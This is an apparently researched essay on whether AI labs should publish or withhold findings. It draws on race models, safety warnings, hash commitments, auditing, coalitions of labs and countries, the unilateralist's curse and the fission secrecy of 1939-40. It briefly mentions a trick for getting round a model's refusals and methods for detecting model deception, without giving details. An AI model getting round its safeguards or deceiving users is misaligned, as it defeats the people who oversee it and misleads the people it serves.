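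Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on research and set the value of a head start to produce that result, so the model can't show that labs race this hard in reality. If the danger at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The model also leaves out income from customers during the takeoff, so it understates how much a company would lose by nearly halting research.

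### Why publishing more may not be enough

Gan lists three ways real releases fall short of this ideal. Labs may publish late, keep some research private, or publish findings that foreign rivals can use.

Even a short delay restores some of the reward for speed. With Gan's values, a six-month head start over two equal rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from 33% to 44%. Google DeepMind reportedly embargoes some papers for up to six months. Private research gives a lab another way to get ahead. The model leaves out foreign rivals, which are a serious difficulty. If three American labs published everything and a Chinese lab published nothing, the Chinese lab would have all their findings as well as its own. The American labs could no longer gain by racing one another, but they would still have reason to race China.

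A paper gives rivals a method but not the chips to use it, so the lab with the most computing power could still finish first. Labs would then compete by buying chips. Gan's model omits this because it treats shared findings as if they gave every lab the same AI at the same time.

Complete publication has its own collective action problem. A lab that secretly withheld its findings while the others published would gain a head start. Gan acknowledges that openness is not self-enforcing, so every lab would have to trust or check the others.

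Partial openness could be worse than either full secrecy or full openness. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. A release that helps a fourth lab catch up with the leaders without reducing the reward for speed makes the race more dangerous.

### Why safety findings are easier to share

Labs' willingness to share a finding depends on whether sharing changes who is likely to win. The philosopher Michael Strevens studied this question for science in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract* (2017), where "communism" is the sociologist Robert Merton's term for the norm that findings belong to the whole scientific community. Strevens showed that if sharing shortens every team's time to a discovery by the same factor, or by the same number of months, each team's chance of being first stays the same.

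In the example below, each lab makes the discovery at a constant rate.

| | Lab A's average time | Lab B's average time | Average wait for the first discovery | Chance that A is first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 12 months | 24 months | 8 months | 67% |
| Sharing halves both times | 6 months | 12 months | 4 months | 67% |
| Sharing helps B more | 9 months | 12 months | 5.1 months | 57% |

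In the second row, both labs can agree to share because the discovery comes sooner and neither lab's chance of being first falls. In the third, A's chance falls by ten percentage points, so A has reason to refuse even though it would finish sooner. If A refuses, B has no reason to share its own findings. Labs might still agree in advance if they didn't know which of them would benefit more, but a leading lab usually believes it is ahead.

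Findings about capabilities often help one lab more than another, for example because one has more chips or has already found half the method. A method for detecting when a model deceives its users may not change who finishes first, but it makes a disaster at any lab less likely. Each lab would suffer from a rival's disaster, so each has a selfish reason to share such a method. Labs therefore give up less by sharing only safety findings than by sharing everything. Withholding capability findings also avoids narrowing the leader's lead, which was Bostrom's main worry.

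Safety research is not always clearly distinct from capabilities research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that safety research can advance capabilities in general, help one rival more than another, or expose sensitive information. In 2017, for example, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on human judgments, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT more helpful.

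Labs may also respond to better safety methods by racing harder. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their old pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the benefit of each improvement Gan tried. Sharing safety findings still reduces the danger in this model, but by less than the labs might expect.

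A leader may sometimes have reason to share capability findings as well. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager model a deal in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. When the prize for winning is large, the deal works only if the laggard is neither too close behind nor too far behind.

### When each effect wins

Publication slows the race if it leaves no lab with much to gain from finishing first. This requires all the serious competitors to publish nearly all their research promptly and to have access to what the others publish. The labs also need similar amounts of computing power, or some other limit on what the best-equipped one can gain. Current AI research meets none of these conditions. A single American lab that published everything would help its rivals catch up while they continued to withhold their own best methods.

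Secrecy makes the race safer if it gives the leader a longer lead and the leader spends the extra time on safety. The lead must be long enough for that work, and the laggard must not respond by taking greater risks. Most estimates put Chinese and open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed ones, so a six-month pause like the one in Bostrom's example could use up the whole lead. An American competitor may be even closer. The racing labs Gan describes keep their findings private but don't slow down, because each gains by finishing before the others.

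## What rivals can see when a lab publishes and when it withholds

When a lab publishes a finding, its rivals learn what it found and when it published, but if the lab withholds the finding, they see only that no paper has appeared.

A rival can conclude little from the fact that a lab hasn't published. As an invented example, suppose a lab has a 40% chance of having made a certain discovery by now. If it has, there is a 50% chance that it publishes, 35% that it keeps the method secret for commercial reasons, 10% that it withholds it for safety, and 5% that only a military uses it.

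| Explanation for the missing paper | Chance beforehand | Chance once no paper has appeared |
|---|---|---|
| The lab has found nothing | 60% | 75% |
| Commercial secrecy | 14% | 17.5% |
| Restraint for safety | 4% | 5% |
| Military use | 2% | 2.5% |

If a rival rewarded the lab every time it stayed silent, only one reward in 20 would be for restraint. The lab could announce that it was withholding something dangerous, but a lab with nothing to report could make the same announcement. Rivals can therefore punish a lab that publishes but can't tell which silent labs deserve a reward.

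Labs that promise to slow their research face a harder problem, because a lab can break that promise in private. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm's new capabilities become visible only when it deploys them. If deployment takes longer, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond, so it gains more by cheating. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), another model of development speed, firms facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will give up first.

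A promise not to publish is easier to check, since a lab that breaks it puts its name on the paper. But a lab could quietly pass the finding to a partner or a friendly university. If the university then published it, other labs couldn't easily tell a leak from an independent discovery. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, a defence of pausing AI development, the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) points out that a pause conditional on rivals' behavior requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence of this kind, which they tend not to do.

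### The missing fission papers

Rivals can infer that research has become secret when publications suddenly stop. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, Flerov was a lieutenant in the Red Army two years later when he came across recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union resume its nuclear research and build one too.

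Flerov was right, but the Kremlin had news of the bomb before his letter. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, report that Soviet intelligence learned of large British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, and that these reports made the Kremlin take more interest in its nuclear scientists. Maslov (1941) had also urged military work before Flerov did, in his February 1941 *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, which cited research papers mostly published abroad.

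Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, give the dates of what followed. On September 28, 1942, the State Defense Committee ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research and report by April 1943 on whether a bomb was possible. The laboratory that would build the bomb opened that April under Igor Kurchatov, who had supervised Flerov's experiments before the war. Flerov returned from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work. The order came the same year as Flerov's letter, so the letter may have helped prompt it. But spies had already supplied stronger evidence than a gap in the journals, and the Soviet Union would probably have started its project without him.

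His inference worked because many physicists had been publishing on fission and then stopped at about the same time. If a field averages two papers a month, appearing at random times, the chance of six months without one is e⁻¹², or about one in 160,000. If it averages one a year, the chance is 61%, so a six-month gap is little evidence of secrecy.

A lab that publishes freely attracts attention to a subject when it stops writing about it. OpenAI has less reason to worry about this because it has said so little about its methods since GPT-4 that rivals would hardly notice one more omission. A lab that still publishes could delay every paper in a broad field by the same period, so that rivals could infer nothing about a particular paper from its delay, but this would also delay harmless work.

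### How rivals respond to what they learn

In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, the importance of luck helps determine whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. They measure it with a number *m*, which they call decisiveness. The higher *m* is, the less luck matters. A state whose score, capability minus safety, is ahead by *d* wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*md*)).

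A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6, and 98% if *m* is 20. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities when *m* is below about 6, and safer for each to know only its own when *m* is higher.

When capabilities are hidden, the danger comes largely from weak states, which cut corners because they expect to be behind. As luck becomes more important, these states change their behavior only slowly, while states that know they are nearly level quickly become more careful because cutting corners then gains them little.

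Decisiveness can also rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much a small lead mattered. By 1942, American officials could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb. If the model is right, publicizing capabilities becomes more dangerous as the goal gets closer.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with three Cold War cases. In one, Soviet secrecy and bluff led the United States to race against a lead that didn't exist. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning them out "like sausages". The United States rapidly built more missiles in response. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet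 Union had four.

Sputnik had the opposite effect to the one that openness would have had in the missile case. President Eisenhower did not treat the American satellite programme as urgent until the Soviet launch in October 1957 showed that the Soviet Union was ahead but could be caught. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, assembled a nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a regional race. This is weak evidence that secrecy prevents races, because few of South Africa's neighbours could have built a bomb even if they had known.

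The missile case is the most troubling one for a lab that withholds research. If the lab's silence leads rivals to overestimate what it has found, they may speed up even though they have learned nothing they can use.

### When a warning reveals progress

A lab that finds a danger may want to warn the people who can protect against it, even if it withholds the details. But the warning also suggests to rivals that the lab's research is going well. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, a November 2026 paper by Haotian Ding of Renmin University of China, models this problem.

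In the model, a lab may have verifiable evidence of a hazard. It also knows whether it has reached an advanced stage that its rival could still reach. The lab either warns the public or stays silent. A warning proves that the hazard exists, so defenders can act on it, but does not directly disclose the lab's stage. The rival then keeps to its schedule or accelerates. An advanced lab loses more if the rival accelerates, because its lead is more valuable.

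In Haotian Ding's numerical example, 70% of labs with evidence of a hazard are advanced, compared with 10% of the rest. A rival that accelerates gains 10 if the lab is advanced and nothing if it isn't. Either way, the rival loses 3, plus another 3 in added risk once the hazard is certain. After a warning, the rival therefore benefits from accelerating only if the chance that the lab is advanced is above 60%.

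A lab gets a benefit *b* from warning, which includes the lower risk of an accident and any subsidy. It pays a cost, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12, for checking and editing the evidence. If the rival accelerates, an advanced lab loses 3 and any other lab loses 1. Let *x* be the probability that the rival accelerates after a warning. The shares of labs with evidence that issue a warning are then

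advanced labs: (*b* − 3*x*)/12

other labs: (*b* − *x*)/12.

This example uses *b* = 4. If the rival never accelerated, both kinds of lab would warn equally often. A warning would then have a 70% chance of coming from an advanced lab, and the rival would want to accelerate. If the rival always accelerated, only 8% of advanced labs with evidence would warn, compared with 25% of the others. The chance that a warning came from an advanced lab would fall to 44%, and the rival would want to keep to its schedule. In equilibrium, the rival accelerates after 61% of warnings, 18% of advanced labs and 28% of others warn, and a warning has exactly a 60% chance of coming from an advanced lab.

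Advanced labs thus stay silent more often than lagging labs with the same evidence. A lab that loses 3 by reporting would warn the public if it were behind but not if it were ahead.

### Paying for warnings

A government could subsidise warnings to encourage more of them. The table shows how the same example changes as the subsidy rises. The last column compares the chance of an accident with what it would be if nobody could issue warnings.

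| Benefit from warning (*b*) | Advanced labs that warn | Other labs that warn | Rival accelerates after a warning | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no subsidy) | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 2.475 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 4 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 7 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

A subsidy leads more of the advanced labs to publish warnings, which makes a warning a stronger sign of progress, so the rival accelerates more often. In this example, a modest subsidy nearly doubles the reduction in risk, but a large one makes warnings do more harm than good. An official who studied only the published warnings could easily miss the change, because the share from advanced labs stays at 60% in the first three rows. The share holds steady because the rival's response deters just enough advanced labs from publishing.

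In the model, warnings always reduce risk when there is no subsidy. A lab that warns only to avoid an accident must expect the defenders' work to reduce risk by more than a faster rival increases it, or it would have kept quiet. This result depends on the accident hurting the lab that gives the warning. It would fail if the defenders mainly protected the lab's own customers while the rival's haste endangered everyone else.

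A confidential channel, which lets a lab warn a smaller group of defenders without its rival finding out, helps more than a larger subsidy. In the example with *b* = 4, a confidential warning is worth 3.75 to the lab, because fewer defenders hear of the hazard. An advanced lab gives up 0.25 by choosing it but loses 3 if a public warning makes the rival accelerate, so it is indifferent between the channels when the chance of acceleration is 0.25/3, or 8%. At any higher chance, every advanced lab would report confidentially, and the rival would have no reason to react to public warnings. The rate of acceleration after a public warning therefore falls from 61% to 8%, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold.

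This result holds only if the channel stays secret in practice. If many software companies suddenly released urgent fixes for the same component, a rival could guess that somebody had warned them.

Real announcements also reveal more than the warnings in the model do. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it published a summary of the model's test results alongside its warning about software flaws. A week later OpenAI expanded a programme, running since February, that gave trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools. Haotian Ding cautions that no one can tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's schedule. Even if it did, OpenAI could have been reacting to the test results instead of the warning.

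OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, is clearer evidence that labs react to news of progress. The company reported that it began a targeted effort within days of hearing rumors that someone else had made a breakthrough. But the rumors were about mathematics and involved no hazard, so the case doesn't show that a safety warning would have the same effect.

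Other models of AI races take what rivals can see as given. Haotian Ding counts *The simple game theory of AI race*, a 2026 working paper by Biais, Landier and Vives, among these models, in which gaps in what rivals can see affect how much risk they take and how far they hold back. In Ding's own model, the lab helps create the gap by deciding whether to speak and to whom.

### Sealed claims

A lab can prove later that it had a finding on a certain date without revealing it now. In 1676 the English scientist Robert Hooke published his law of springs as a scrambled string of letters, and gave the solution two years later. Today a lab would use a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Anyone with the file can compute the same string in a moment, but for a sound hash function there is no practical way to work back to the file or to make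 a second file with the same string. The lab would proceed as follows:

1. It writes up the finding, adds a long random number, and computes the hash of the whole file.
2. It publishes the hash somewhere that fixes the date, such as a newspaper.
3. When it is ready to disclose the finding, it releases the file, and anyone can check that the hash matches.

The random number prevents guessing. Without it, a rival could compute the hashes of many likely sentences until one matched.

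Such a commitment could reduce what a lab loses by withholding a finding, because the lab could still claim credit after a rival published it. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a lab that published alone got 5 and the lab that withheld got 0. If the commitment moved 2.5 of that credit to the lab that withheld, each would get 2.5. A lab would then get 3 by withholding instead of 2.5 by publishing if its rival withheld, and 2.5 instead of 1 if its rival published, so both labs would do better to withhold. Assuming that much credit would move is optimistic, since scientists usually credit whoever published first, and a hash doesn't help a lab that publishes mainly to attract customers.

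The hash proves only that the lab had that exact file by that date. It does not show that the method works, that the lab kept it from its own military, or that the lab withheld it for safety rather than profit. A lab could also commit to many contradictory guesses and reveal only the one that turned out to be right. To make its motive easier to judge, the lab could state in the file why it is withholding the method and under what condition it will publish, for example once browser makers have fixed a flaw. Readers could then check whether the lab published when that condition was met.

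A lab that publishes a hash only when it has made a discovery reveals that it has one, much as the absence of fission papers did. It could avoid this by publishing a hash every month, hashing a blank page when it had nothing to report. But then it would get no credit for restraint until it published the file, and it might never publish the most dangerous findings.

### Registries and auditors

A registry stores the finding itself. The French Academy of Sciences has long accepted sealed envelopes from scientists who want to establish priority. In February 1940 the mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin, then a soldier in the French army, sent it a paper on random processes. Doeblin died that June. When the academy opened the envelope in 2000, mathematicians found that he had anticipated important later work, but nobody had been able to build on his paper for 60 years.

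If a registry's staff could read the deposits, they could do more than prove dates. They could confirm to other labs that a member was withholding something dangerous, without describing it, so that those labs knew whom to reward. If two labs had deposited the same method, the staff could tell each that another lab had it too, and so keep both from publishing out of fear. But the registry would also collect the most dangerous findings in one place, where a single theft could expose them all. American and Chinese labs would also be unlikely to trust the same staff.

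Haotian Ding suggests requiring labs to submit logs of safety evaluations to an oversight body or outside evaluator. By comparing the logs with public warnings, it could see which labs had evidence of a hazard and said nothing. The logs would have to stay confidential because, in the numerical example, the rival would always accelerate after seeing a report that a lab was forced to publish. Such a report would have a 70% chance of coming from an advanced lab, compared with 60% for a voluntary warning.

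Outside auditors can compare a lab's records with its deposits, question its staff and examine how it decides what to publish. They can establish that the lab followed its rules in the cases they saw. The lab still influences what they see and may report, as when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

None of these methods proves that a lab is hiding nothing else. An auditor who checks a random tenth of a lab's projects will probably find a common fault, but cannot find a project that the lab left off the list. The auditor could look for missing projects by comparing the lab's total computing use with the amount its listed projects needed. That might expose a large secret training run, but it would easily miss a discovery that needed little computing. If an auditor could account for 99% of a lab's $10 billion annual computing bill, the remaining $100 million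 would still be about 340 times the $294,000 spent on computing to turn DeepSeek's base model into R1.

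## How many labs must withhold before it matters

A partial coalition is a group of labs or countries that withhold a finding while others can still publish it. In the earlier example with six equal labs, each lab that joined added more delay than the one before. Real labs are unequal. One may be months from a result that another would not reach in ten years, so the number of members is a poor guide to what a coalition can achieve.

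Let *C* be the rate at which the members together would find and publish a particular result, and *O* the rate for everyone else. Without a coalition, the average wait for publication is 1/(*C* + *O*) years. If the members withhold, it is 1/*O*, so the coalition multiplies the wait by

1 + *C*/*O*.

| Members' rate per year (*C*) | Outsiders' rate per year (*O*) | Average wait if all publish | Average wait if members withhold |
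|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 4 months | 24 months |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 months | 4.8 months |

The members give up the same amount in both rows, but they gain 20 months in the first and 2.4 in the second. The result is the same whether the members are five labs or one very productive lab. These rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often particular labs rediscover and publish what others withhold.

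The rates also depend on the finding. A company that publishes hundreds of papers a year adds nothing to *O* if none of its staff work on the problem, while three university cryptographers might account for most of *O*. A coalition with the right members for one finding may therefore be useless for another.

### When members stay

This example again uses six equal labs, each with a rate of 0.5 a year, and assumes that a lab loses as much by withholding as it would gain from three months of delay. As before, a lab would join if three others already had, but not if fewer had. The table shows whether members would then stay. Payoffs are in months of delay, relative to the case where every lab publishes.

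| Labs that withhold | Payoff to a lab that withholds | Payoff to a lab that would publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 17 | 20 |

Leaving a coalition of three raises a lab's payoff from 1 to 2, but leaving a coalition of four lowers it from 5 to 4, so a lab stays once there are four. Restraint is therefore harder to start than to keep. Labs could avoid the difficult start with a pledge that takes effect only once four of them have signed.

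The economist Thomas Schelling analysed choices of this kind in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). Many hockey players then went without helmets because the others did, although one said that nobody would mind if the league made them all wear one. Schelling defined *k* as the smallest number of members who could restrain themselves, while the others did as they liked, and each still be better off than if nobody showed restraint. In the example, *k* is 3. Three labs that withhold get 1 each instead of 0, but they would need an enforceable contract because each is still tempted to leave, while four would hold together without one.

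Labs that withhold research gain little if enough outsiders publish the same work. Whalers who limit their catch face the same problem when enough other ships hunt without limit. A lighthouse is different, because shipowners can pay for it once enough of them share the cost, however many others use the light. If universities and small companies outside the six labs would publish the same work, then whether it is worthwhile for all six to withhold it depends on how soon those outsiders would publish.

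| Average time these outsiders would take to publish | Result if all six labs withhold |
|---|---|
| More than about 10 months | The labs benefit, and none gains by leaving |
| About 5 to 10 months | The labs benefit, but each would gain by leaving |
| Less than about 5 months | The cost to each lab exceeds the benefit |

For example, if the outsiders would take six months, the six labs lengthen the average wait from 2.4 months to 6 by withholding. That gain of 3.6 months is worth more to each lab than what it gives up, which is equivalent to 3 months of delay. But a lab that stopped withholding would shorten the wait by only 1.2 months and give up nothing, so the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. With fewer outsiders, they would be in a stag hunt instead.

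Schelling adds that a rule can change the payoffs simply by existing. A player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but a baseball player whose league requires one does not. Similarly, recruits may assume that a lab that doesn't publish has found nothing, but they have less reason to if the lab and its main competitors follow the same rule.

### Why environmental treaties stay small

No court can force a country to keep a treaty, so the economist Scott Barrett asked which agreements would survive without enforcement. In his theory, an agreement is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In one of his examples, published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), ten identical countries can cut pollution. Each unit of reduction, wherever it happens, is worth 10 to every country, and a country that cuts *q* units pays 0.125*q*². On its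 own, a country cuts 40 units. Treaty members choose the cuts that are best for the group, so each member cuts more as the membership grows.

| Members | Cut by each member | Payoff to a member | Payoff to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 9 | 360 | 16,600 | 32,600 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – |

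A country that leaves a three-member treaty gets a payoff of 4,600, the same as it had as a member, so it gains nothing by leaving. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out. The treaty therefore stops at three members and raises the countries' combined payoff from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation.

A coalition that withholds research can grow larger than the one in the pollution example. There, each unit of reduction is worth the same however much others have already done, but when labs withhold a finding, getting the last few to hold back is worth far more than getting the first few. Treaty members also have to make deeper and more expensive cuts as the treaty grows, whereas a lab may give up about as much by withholding a paper in a group of two as in a group of five.

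That last assumption could fail because when most labs are silent, the few that publish get all the attention. A lab that leaves a coalition of five shortens the average wait by 12 months, but it would still leave if it valued being one of only two publishers more than those 12 months. The coalition would then break up just as it was becoming most useful.

*A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) found that three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation on some problems, while 200 can sustain it on others. But as the FAO paper explains, treaties that nearly every country can sustain tend to achieve little, because they require hardly more than countries would have done anyway. An agreement among American labs to withhold the training recipes they already keep secret would be stable because it would hardly change what they do.

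### Ten careful labs

The labs in these examples publish because they gain by it, but labs that care only about the public good can also publish too much. If ten labs hold the same dangerous finding, and each has an independent 10% chance of judging it safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem after the winner's curse, the tendency of the winning bidder at an auction to have overestimated what the item is worth. When any one of *N* labs can act alone, the most optimistic lab decides for all of them. If each has a chance *p* of wrongly judging the finding safe, the chance of publication is

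1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

The formula assumes that labs make mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same flawed evaluation, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance would stay closer to 10%.

Labs can reduce the problem by sharing their evidence before anyone decides. But describing a dangerous finding to nine other labs may spread it, and a lab may not know which others already have it. Bostrom and colleagues note that a lab can also correct for the curse on its own. Its decision to publish changes the outcome only if every other lab has decided to withhold, so it should ask whether it would still trust its judgment if all nine disagreed. In their numerical example with two labs, each should publish only if the benefit seems to exceed the harm by about half the typical error in such estimates. With four labs, the margin rises to a full typical error.

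Their remaining remedy is for labs to defer to a law, a vote or a single decision-maker, whatever each privately believes. If one lab decided for all ten, the chance of publication would fall from 65% to 10%. If publication needed six votes out of ten, the chance would fall to about one in 7,000. If only seven labs agreed to be bound by a majority vote, the other three alone would still create a 27% chance of publication.

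A rule that lets any one lab block publication would block too many harmless methods. If each of ten labs had a 10% chance of mistaking a harmless method for a dangerous one, they would block 65% of harmless methods. A majority vote avoids both this error and that of publishing dangerous methods, provided most labs judge correctly.

Bostrom and colleagues consider one objection to their own advice, that many people who defied their peers turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of the officials with access to them presumably opposed publication. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a fair vote on Ellsberg's leak might have included the public. They add that the curse may have helped to correct excessive deference among past scholars, but that scientists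 now win prizes for originality. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on an internet forum, argues that unilateral action is mostly beneficial.

For AI, whether a lab should defer to the others depends largely on what it would publish. Deferring makes sense for an attack on banking software, which can do its damage as soon as one lab publishes it. Evidence that the labs' own products are dangerous is closer to Ellsberg's case, because all ten labs could have a commercial reason to vote to withhold it.

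### What happened in 1939

Early in 1939, physicists in New York and Paris were testing whether a uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits. If it did, those neutrons might split other atoms and start a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that Germany would use such results to build a bomb and asked other physicists to withhold them.

Leo Szilard's 1939 campaign to keep fission research secret nearly succeeded, according to the historian Spencer Weart in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Enrico Fermi, who led the New York work, disliked secrecy but let the journal *Physical Review* delay his group's papers. A group in Washington agreed to withhold future results, prominent British physicists promised their support, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. That left Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, which had already reported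 in March that splitting uranium releases neutrons. In April it published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per split. The true number is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and the paper may have prompted similar warnings in the Soviet Union.

Weart believes only the New York and Paris groups were doing this kind of experiment at the time. The case therefore resembles the table's second row. Szilard persuaded most of the laboratories he approached, but one of the two that mattered did not agree to withhold its results.

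The American government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes Joliot's refusal to a single letter that had appeared in *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined. Weart, who used the participants' papers and interviews, gives a fuller explanation. In February, Szilard had told Joliot to expect a cable if the Americans decided on secrecy, and for weeks none came. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard did and did not mention secrecy. An American news service then wrongly reported that the Washington group had already made the French discovery. Joliot also believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep to the plan, and needed credit for discoveries to raise money for research on nuclear power. Better communication might have removed some of these reasons, but not his need for credit.

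Bostrom and colleagues use another physicist, Joseph Rotblat, as a possible example of the curse. Rotblat kept quiet about the chain reaction until war broke out, then told colleagues and, in their account, set off Britain's bomb project. Weart's chronology makes this doubtful, because George Thomson had already decided to warn the British government after reading the French paper that spring.

### How secrecy took hold in 1940

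After war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard withheld one of his own papers in February 1940. That spring Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that graphite, a form of carbon, could be used in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but he complied when George Pegram, a senior colleague, also asked. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper that pointed to plutonium as a bomb material.

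Then, on June 15, *Physical Review* published the discovery of neptunium, the first step on Turner's route to plutonium. The two discoverers at Berkeley had not noticed the connection. In the unilateralist's curse, someone weighs the danger and judges it acceptable, but these two had not weighed it at all. A coalition can't rely on members to withhold a finding if they don't know why it matters.

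Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin solved this problem by persuading journal editors to send papers on uranium to a committee of physicists. The official history dates the proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. Within weeks of Breit's letters to the editors, the committee controlled what Americans published on fission, without a government order. Breit made it easier to join by promising to print the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Germany's defeat of France also helped. The Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

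### What the graphite secret achieved

In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite made by Siemens and concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons to be used in a reactor. German scientists turned to heavy water but never obtained enough of it. Weart suggests that the war might conceivably have gone differently if Fermi had published his figure for carbon's neutron absorption.

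Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute the importance of Bothe's error. They recalculated the wartime results with modern data and found that both sides had used the wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. By the corrected figures, the Siemens graphite still contained impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, a powerful neutron absorber, compared with 1.4 to 3.4 in the American samples. They argue that Bothe, though wrong about pure carbon, was right that the graphite available to him was impractical.

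Fermi's figure would have shown the Germans that purer graphite was worth looking for. But within months of Bothe's experiment, another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had found the boron. Germany lacked the exceptionally pure petroleum coke that American manufacturers used to make their best graphite, and its imports of American coke had ended in January 1940. Physicists still disagree about whether a reactor could have worked with German graphite. Keeping the figure secret may therefore have delayed Germany only slightly. It also misled the British, who likewise regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

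The physicists of 1940 had several advantages that AI labs lack. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office, whereas an AI researcher can post a paper online without asking anyone. The war had already led the main outsiders to stop publishing for their own reasons, so *O* was low. Chinese AI labs, by contrast, publish because it brings them users and recruits. On the other hand, the leading American AI labs already withhold much of their work, a practice Fermi's generation considered improper. The physicists' sudden silence also risked being noticed, and Georgy Flerov did notice the missing papers.

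### Coalitions of countries

The graphite case suggests treating findings differently according to whether outsiders have the means to use or rediscover them. For AI the scarce material is usually compute. Only a few companies can discover how to keep a very large training run stable, but a student may stumble on a trick for getting round a model's refusals. The table compares two such findings, using these illustrative publication rates per year:

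| | United States | Its allies | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs frontier compute | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Doesn't need it | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The American rate for the first finding is lower than the Chinese one because the leading American labs already keep most such findings secret. The average waits are then:

| Who withholds | Needs frontier compute | Doesn't need it |
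|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 months | 2 months |
| The United States | 8.6 months | 3 months |
| The United States and its allies | 10 months | 4 months |
| The United States and China | 30 months | 6 months |
| All of these | 60 months | 12 months |

With these rates, a US-only coalition delays either finding by less than three months. Adding the allies lengthens the delay a little. Adding China instead lengthens it by almost two years for the first finding, but by only three months for the second, because many people elsewhere could still publish it. The comparison assumes that each government can bind its universities as well as its companies, which American policy on fundamental research makes unlikely. A coalition of companies alone would produce a shorter delay, especially for the second finding.

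The US–China coalition is also easier to hold together for the finding that needs frontier compute. If either country left, the wait for that finding would shorten by at least 18 months, while the wait for the other would shorten by only three. Speed of development raises a similar problem, since Gan found that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which also models development rather than publication, warns that an agreement between two countries lasts only while each has time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

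A coalition that includes China suits dangers that the American and Chinese governments both fear from third parties, such as criminal attacks on banks, but it can't keep a finding from China. An American government that wants to stay ahead of China has to choose between the two smaller coalitions, and neither stops Chinese labs from making the discovery themselves.

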